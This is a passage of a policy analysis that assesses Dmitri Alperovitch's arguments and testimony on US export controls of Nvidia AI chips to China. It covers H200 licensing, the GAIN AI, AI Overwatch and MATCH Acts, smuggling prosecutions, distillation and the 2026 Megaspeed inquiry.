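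He also complained that the United States had received nothing in return. He said he could have understood trading the H200 for rare earths, but that China had not even asked for the chip when Trump met Xi Jinping. This position left more room for bargaining than his testimony four months later, in which he opposed any licence for advanced AI chips.

### Scarce chips and the GAIN AI Act

American agencies had told Alperovitch they could not get enough chips to run their AI models, and sales to China would draw on the same limited supply. Nvidia's best answer is that the H200 belongs to an older generation than Blackwell. Selling H200s to China does little to reduce the supply of newer chips for American buyers, unless making H200s uses memory or factory capacity that could have gone into Blackwells.

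The Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its defence bill in October 2025. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), the act would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before exporting to countries such as China, and barred them from offering foreign buyers better prices. Schneider said Microsoft and Amazon Web Services supported the measure. Both stood to gain from it because they compete for Nvidia's chips. Amazon Web Services also has an employee on Silverado's council.

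Alperovitch called the Act a "no-brainer", but it was weaker than his military argument requires. It would have worked almost like a ban during a shortage but allowed sales once supply caught up. If an H200 in China is a military danger, it remains one when chips are plentiful. The Act makes more sense as a compromise that could attract lawmakers who cared about American companies but not much about the Chinese army.

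It still failed. Alperovitch credited Huang with killing it but hoped Congress would revive it. Congress left it out of the final defence act, which Trump signed on 18 December, and the three successes Scott celebrated in the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025) concerned other measures. The principle has since returned in the AI Overwatch Act, which Alperovitch supports partly because it would stop exports from reducing supply at home.

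He feared that the H200 decision would also undermine other controls. The chip contains high-bandwidth memory, which Washington does not let companies sell to China separately. He had heard that officials were also discussing looser rules on chipmaking equipment, which would help the Chinese company Huawei make more of its Ascend AI chips. Allowing H200 sales is inconsistent with the memory ban, but the ban keeps Huawei from putting the memory in its own chips, and memory already built into an H200 is hard to reuse that way. Congress has since moved toward tighter equipment rules with the MATCH Act.

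### Does Nvidia's software lock customers in?

Nvidia's main argument for selling to China concerns CUDA, the software programmers use to write programs for its chips. A company that has written its programs for CUDA has to rewrite and retest them before it can use another maker's chips. Nvidia argues that Chinese developers will keep building on American technology if they can keep buying its chips, but will buy from Huawei if Washington cuts them off, giving Huawei the money and users to improve its own chips and software.

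Even some people who want tighter controls share the goal. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated the day before Alperovitch's thread, begins by calling for American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide.

Alperovitch thinks the lock-in is imaginary. "There is no addiction," he told ChinaTalk, "chips aren't cocaine." He noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all designing their own chips, that the leading models at the time, Claude and Gemini, had reportedly been trained on Amazon's and Google's chips, and that AI could now translate code from one system to another. He also argued that no large company wants to depend on a single expensive supplier that can't meet demand.

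These examples show that rich companies with excellent engineers can leave CUDA. They are weaker evidence that universities and small companies can, because rewriting their code may cost them more than it saves. He was also inconsistent about how long switching takes. He said American companies needed months, but that Chinese ones would move to Huawei "in days or weeks".

He had a better reply on Huawei, arguing that Beijing will pay for its chips whatever Washington does and was already planning to limit H200 imports to protect demand for Huawei's chips. Such limits would weaken both sides' arguments. If Beijing needs to limit imports, it must believe that Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei, as Nvidia says, but the limits would also keep Nvidia from selling enough to do much damage.

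Alperovitch also accused Huang of hypocrisy. He said that if restrictions only encourage rivals to innovate, Nvidia should give CUDA to its competitor AMD. The comparison fails because Nvidia was proposing to sell China finished chips, not the designs or software behind them. Nvidia already sells such chips to its competitors Google and Amazon.

Alperovitch's case against lock-in conflicts with his case for denial. If Chinese companies can switch to Huawei within weeks, losing access to Nvidia should not hold them back for long. The scarcity of Huawei's chips resolves most of this conflict. Software may be easy to move, but controls on equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make. As Alperovitch told Congress, DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and never money.

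Alperovitch told ChinaTalk both that China would not get enough Nvidia chips to become dependent on them and that the sales would let it catch up. Both claims can be true because China starts with so little compute. Schneider cited an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States and its allies had about 13 times as much compute as China. If they had 13 units and sent one to China, they would lose 8 percent of their compute while China's would double, and the ratio would fall from 13:1 to 6:1. That could be enough to supply China's best AI companies while most of its industry still ran on Huawei chips.

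This defence of the ban works only while Huawei is short of chips, and Alperovitch expects Huawei to catch up eventually. The easier it is to switch chips, the sooner the ban will lose its effect once Huawei can produce enough. His position therefore depends more on the controls on chipmaking equipment than his attacks on the H200 decision suggest.

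## 2026: the testimony to Congress and the Nvidia smuggling inquiry

Alperovitch set out his fullest policy programme on 16 April 2026, at a House Select Committee hearing on how China obtains American AI technology. He argued that a shortage of compute is what holds China back, and used that claim to support proposals on AI chips, chipmaking equipment, smuggling, distillation and cloud computing. He also repeated, more briefly, Silverado's case for tariffs on legacy chips inside finished goods.

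### Is compute the binding constraint?

Alperovitch calls compute the "binding constraint", meaning that more talent, money or data would not help China much without more processing power. He says large models trained on general material routinely beat smaller ones trained on specialised material. If so, a country short of compute cannot make up for the shortage by collecting better data.

His evidence that the shortage hurts Chinese labs comes from DeepSeek's founder, who said the company needed twice the computing power of its foreign competitors to get the same results. This one executive's estimate supports the claim that Chinese labs work at a disadvantage, but not the stronger claim that nothing else matters.

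The case for urgency rests on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Alperovitch describes a threshold beyond which the leading country's advantage compounds and other countries may never catch up. Rhodium Group instead sees a spectrum, from models that help write code, which AI companies have used for years, to models that build their successors without human help, which are not yet possible but may be close. Delaying China by a year could decide the contest if there is a sharp threshold, but if progress is gradual, it would gain the United States about a year, and the side effects of controls, such as faster Chinese self-reliance, would matter more.

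Rhodium Group also estimated how far policy could change the gap. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In 2027, strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American advantage from 6 times to 12 times. If American compute is the same in both cases, that means Chinese companies would lose half of theirs. The estimates for 2030 depend heavily on how many chips China can make itself:

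| US policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures support Alperovitch's view that loopholes matter. They also show that strict enforcement would achieve no more if China's chip industry were strong than a transactional policy would if it were weak.

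Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That is probably right, since even a seventeenth of American compute could train strong models if China concentrated it in a few labs. But Alperovitch's stated aim is to keep the United States ahead, which is easier than stopping China, and his proposals on distillation and cloud customers go beyond hardware.

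### A ban on chip sales and the AI Overwatch Act

Alperovitch told the committee that Washington should grant no licences to export advanced AI chips to China, "period". He endorsed the AI Overwatch Act as a sound framework for achieving this. He said the Act would require the administration to notify Congress before approving a sale, verify safeguards against military use, and make sure exports did not reduce supply at home.

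A total ban goes much further than the Act. The Act's notification requirement gives Congress time to object, but a sale could still go ahead if Congress did nothing. Its rules on safeguards and domestic supply make sense only if some sales are allowed. The Act was a compromise for Alperovitch, although his testimony presents it as a way to carry out the ban.

The bill has since become stricter. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got it into the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing objected that the bill's chip measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By December the Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that Washington still allows H200 sales case by case.

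The December version is therefore tougher than the one Alperovitch endorsed in April but still falls short of what he wanted. Senator Scott had given his approval, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expected Congress to pass the Act, the MATCH Act and a third measure by the end of the year. None had become law by 5 December.

Alperovitch wants to go further with companies designated as Chinese military end users and forbid sales of any electronics to them, with no exceptions. His example is Tencent, which is on a Pentagon list that does not by itself restrict exports.

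US rules forbid Americans from supporting certain foreign activities, including military intelligence. He also argues that selling advanced AI chips to any Chinese company could break these rules, because Chinese law can compel any company to help the armed forces or intelligence services.

The argument gives a good reason to distrust a buyer's promise of civilian use. But it is too broad to serve as a legal test, because the Chinese state could also compel a company to hand over its lorries or office computers. AI chips differ from these in their military value, so Congress would do better to write a rule about the chips than to treat every Chinese company as part of the army.

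### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

Controls on finished chips will lose their effect if China can make its own. Alperovitch points out that Huawei's 7-nanometre chips, made with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, should have surprised nobody, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had shown in 2019 that this was possible. He wants controls on DUV lithography, priority for American factories when equipment is scarce, and pressure on allies to match US rules, with the foreign direct product rule as a fallback.

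He supports the request with import figures. China bought $10.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from abroad in 2016 and a record $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23 to 9 percent. By those shares, imports from the United States nearly doubled, from about $2.5 billion to about $4.6 billion, but imports from everywhere else grew much faster, from about $8.2 billion to $46.5 billion.

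The statement gives no source for the figures and does not explain how a machine's country of origin was determined. If the figures come from customs records, a machine that an American company builds in Malaysia probably counts as Malaysian. American companies' real share could then be well above 9 percent, and Washington would have more influence over the trade than a 9 percent share suggests. The totals also include equipment for legacy chips, so they do not show how much China spent on making AI chips. The figures do support his main point that Washington cannot cut off the supply by restricting shipments from American soil.

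The MATCH Act would tighten these controls. In April, Alperovitch called it a strong step forward but said controls also had to cover DUV machines. In December, McGuire said the bill would ban exports to China of all immersion DUV machines made by ASML, the Dutch lithography company. These machines put water between the lens and the silicon to print finer circuits, and they are the most sophisticated chipmaking tools China can still buy.

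The ban would meet most of his request, but it would not remove the machines that made Huawei's 7-nanometre chips, which are already in Chinese factories. It would limit how fast China can add capacity, the most important variable in Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030. It would also reduce a Dutch company's sales, which risks the kind of quarrel with allies that CoCom caused.

### Smuggling cases and civil penalties

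Alperovitch's case for stronger enforcement rests on a series of prosecutions. Most of those he cites were at the stage of charges, which prosecutors still had to prove. The last case in this table comes from Fortune (2026) and the others from his testimony:

| Date | Alleged or proven conduct | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Shipping 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, with nearly $4 million in payments from China | Four people charged |
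| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper: exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Two people charged; the testimony states a Texas businessman's part as fact |
| January 2026 | Stealing more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and related hardware | Former Google engineer convicted on 14 counts |
| March 2026 | Diverting Super Micro servers to China through a Southeast Asian front company | Three people charged, including a Super Micro co-founder |
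| March 2026 | Conspiring to smuggle restricted technology | Three people accused; prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges |

Alperovitch reports only one conviction, for stealing designs, and neither a ban on chip sales nor a location check would have prevented that theft. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) later reports the conviction of a Super Micro contractor in a case involving more than $300 million of servers, but this report is unreliable because it also describes the case as an indictment.

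The Super Micro case is by far the largest, but Alperovitch describes its size in two ways in his testimony. In one passage, he says the defendants allegedly diverted about $2.5 billion of servers to China. In another, he says the operation earned $2.5 billion in sales. The two amounts are the same only if every server sold went on to China.

Independent researchers have traced much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the Super Micro figure. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, hidden inside larger contracts. These are minimum figures, because smugglers try to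 stay out of the records researchers use. The two sets of evidence confirm that smuggling happens through several routes, but its total size remains very uncertain.

Alperovitch wants the government to rely less on criminal trials and more on civil penalties. Besides fines and the loss of export privileges, he suggests excluding violators from government procurement and naming them publicly. These penalties could work well against a server maker or chip designer with a business to protect, but less well against a front company, which can close and reopen under another name. The lower standard of proof in civil cases also raises the risk of punishing a seller whose customer lied to it, so the penalties should depend on whether the seller ignored obvious warning signs.

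### Distillation and cloud customers

A Chinese lab can also benefit from American chips without buying any. In distillation, it sends many questions to a stronger American model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the compute and research behind those answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts to distill its model Claude. Alperovitch told TechCrunch that distillation was part of the reason for China's rapid progress, and that "now we know this for a fact" (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of mining Claude*, 2026). He thought this gave Washington even more reason to block chip sales to the companies.

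Anthropic can see activity on its own service, so its report is good evidence that someone ran a large operation, but weaker evidence of how much the copied answers improved Chinese models. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. The episode complicates Alperovitch's premise, because a lab that can learn from a stronger model needs less compute to reach a given level. He would presumably reply that such a lab still needs chips to train on the answers and to serve its users.

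In his testimony, Alperovitch asked Congress to direct the FBI to work with AI companies and large cloud providers to find, prosecute and stop the people funding these accounts. The accounts are hard to detect because each can look ordinary. If 24,000 accounts sent 100 questions each, the operator would collect 2.4 million answers without any one account standing out. Investigators would need to link accounts through payments, network addresses or similar questions. Prosecutors could pursue middlemen in the United States or friendly countries but have little chance of arresting staff in China, so blocking accounts is likely to achieve more than trials.

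Chinese companies can more simply rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet, so the chips never enter China. Alperovitch cites a plan by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to assemble Blackwell systems in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean provider. He wants "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, that would make cloud companies check who is renting their chips and stop Chinese companies from training models on them.

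The Trump administration went further on 16 November 2026 with a BIS rule that, as McGuire explains it, prohibits Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the AI chips they may not buy. It also requires a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Providers still need to check customers' identities to obey the rental ban, since a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a new company with a local address. The rule therefore makes Alperovitch's proposal more useful, because providers would now have to refuse any banned rental that a check revealed.

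### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how such an arrangement could get past the older rules. In October 2023, BIS blocked sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly created Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and within four days Nvidia had certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. McGuire, citing New York Times reporting, writes that Megaspeed had no customers or relevant experience at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

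Megaspeed then won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The sellers did not need licences because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper, so refusing every licence for China would not have stopped these sales. Checking who owned and financed the buyer might have stopped them.

In December 2025, Nvidia defended its customer Megaspeed, saying it had repeatedly visited the company's facilities, found no evidence of diversion and confirmed that the chips were where they should be, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). But Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list that June. If both accounts are accurate, Nvidia publicly vouched for the company six months after deciding to stop selling to it. Megaspeed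 kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

Nvidia's statement could be true even if Chinese companies remotely used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Neither an inspector nor Alperovitch's location check would detect that use, because the chips would be in the right place. Location verification would help only if someone moved the chips to China. The inquiry therefore supports his demand for customer checks more strongly than his better-known proposal for tracking chips.

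The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports of, among other things, undisclosed ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and was back by 23 November. Alperovitch was a guest on PBS News both days, in *What Huang's resignation mean for chipmakers, AI and U.S. national security* (2026) and *Experts weigh national security implications of Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026).

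The reports about the government matter more for export controls. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed sanctions for months. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to BIS's Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters generally cannot supply without a licence. If the reports are right, BIS had a suspect and the power to act but lacked the will, and new laws and tracking tools alone cannot fix that.

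Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips to China, but had not known that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he could not be held accountable for who his customers sold to. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found Huang's answers evasive. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

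Huang's answer about his customers points to a gap in the export controls, which do not stop a Chinese company's affiliate in the United States from buying AI chips. McGuire thinks some of Megaspeed's chips may have come through Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Alperovitch's testimony does not directly address this gap. Closing it would require rules on domestic sales as well as exports.

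### What became of the H200 sales and his predictions

The administration opened a licensing route for H200s in January 2026, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) records. But China "chose not to" approve the purchases, according to the conservative outlet TheBlaze. This fits Alperovitch's argument that Beijing would protect demand for Huawei's chips. The decision he called a disaster therefore probably sent far fewer chips to China than he feared, although the licensing route remains open.

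Alperovitch predicted in December 2025 that the H200 was "probably the start" of wider sales, first of Blackwell and then of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. A year later this had not happened. Feith testified to the Senate in June 2026 that the administration's main policy was still to keep Blackwells out of China, though he thought its chip policy had become less clear. Congress is now close to writing a temporary Blackwell ban into law. Alperovitch had allowed for this, telling ChinaTalk that Trump often changes his mind and that Congress might demand a say over exports.

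Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act, so the looser equipment rules he feared now look unlikely. The November rule also restored limits on Chinese shell companies that order AI chips from TSMC and Samsung.

His boldest prediction was that Chinese models, which he put at most 12 months behind, would quickly catch up and take the lead with the help of large legal chip sales. Rhodium Group still described an American lead in December 2026, but that is not a fair test of his reasoning because those sales do not seem to have taken place.
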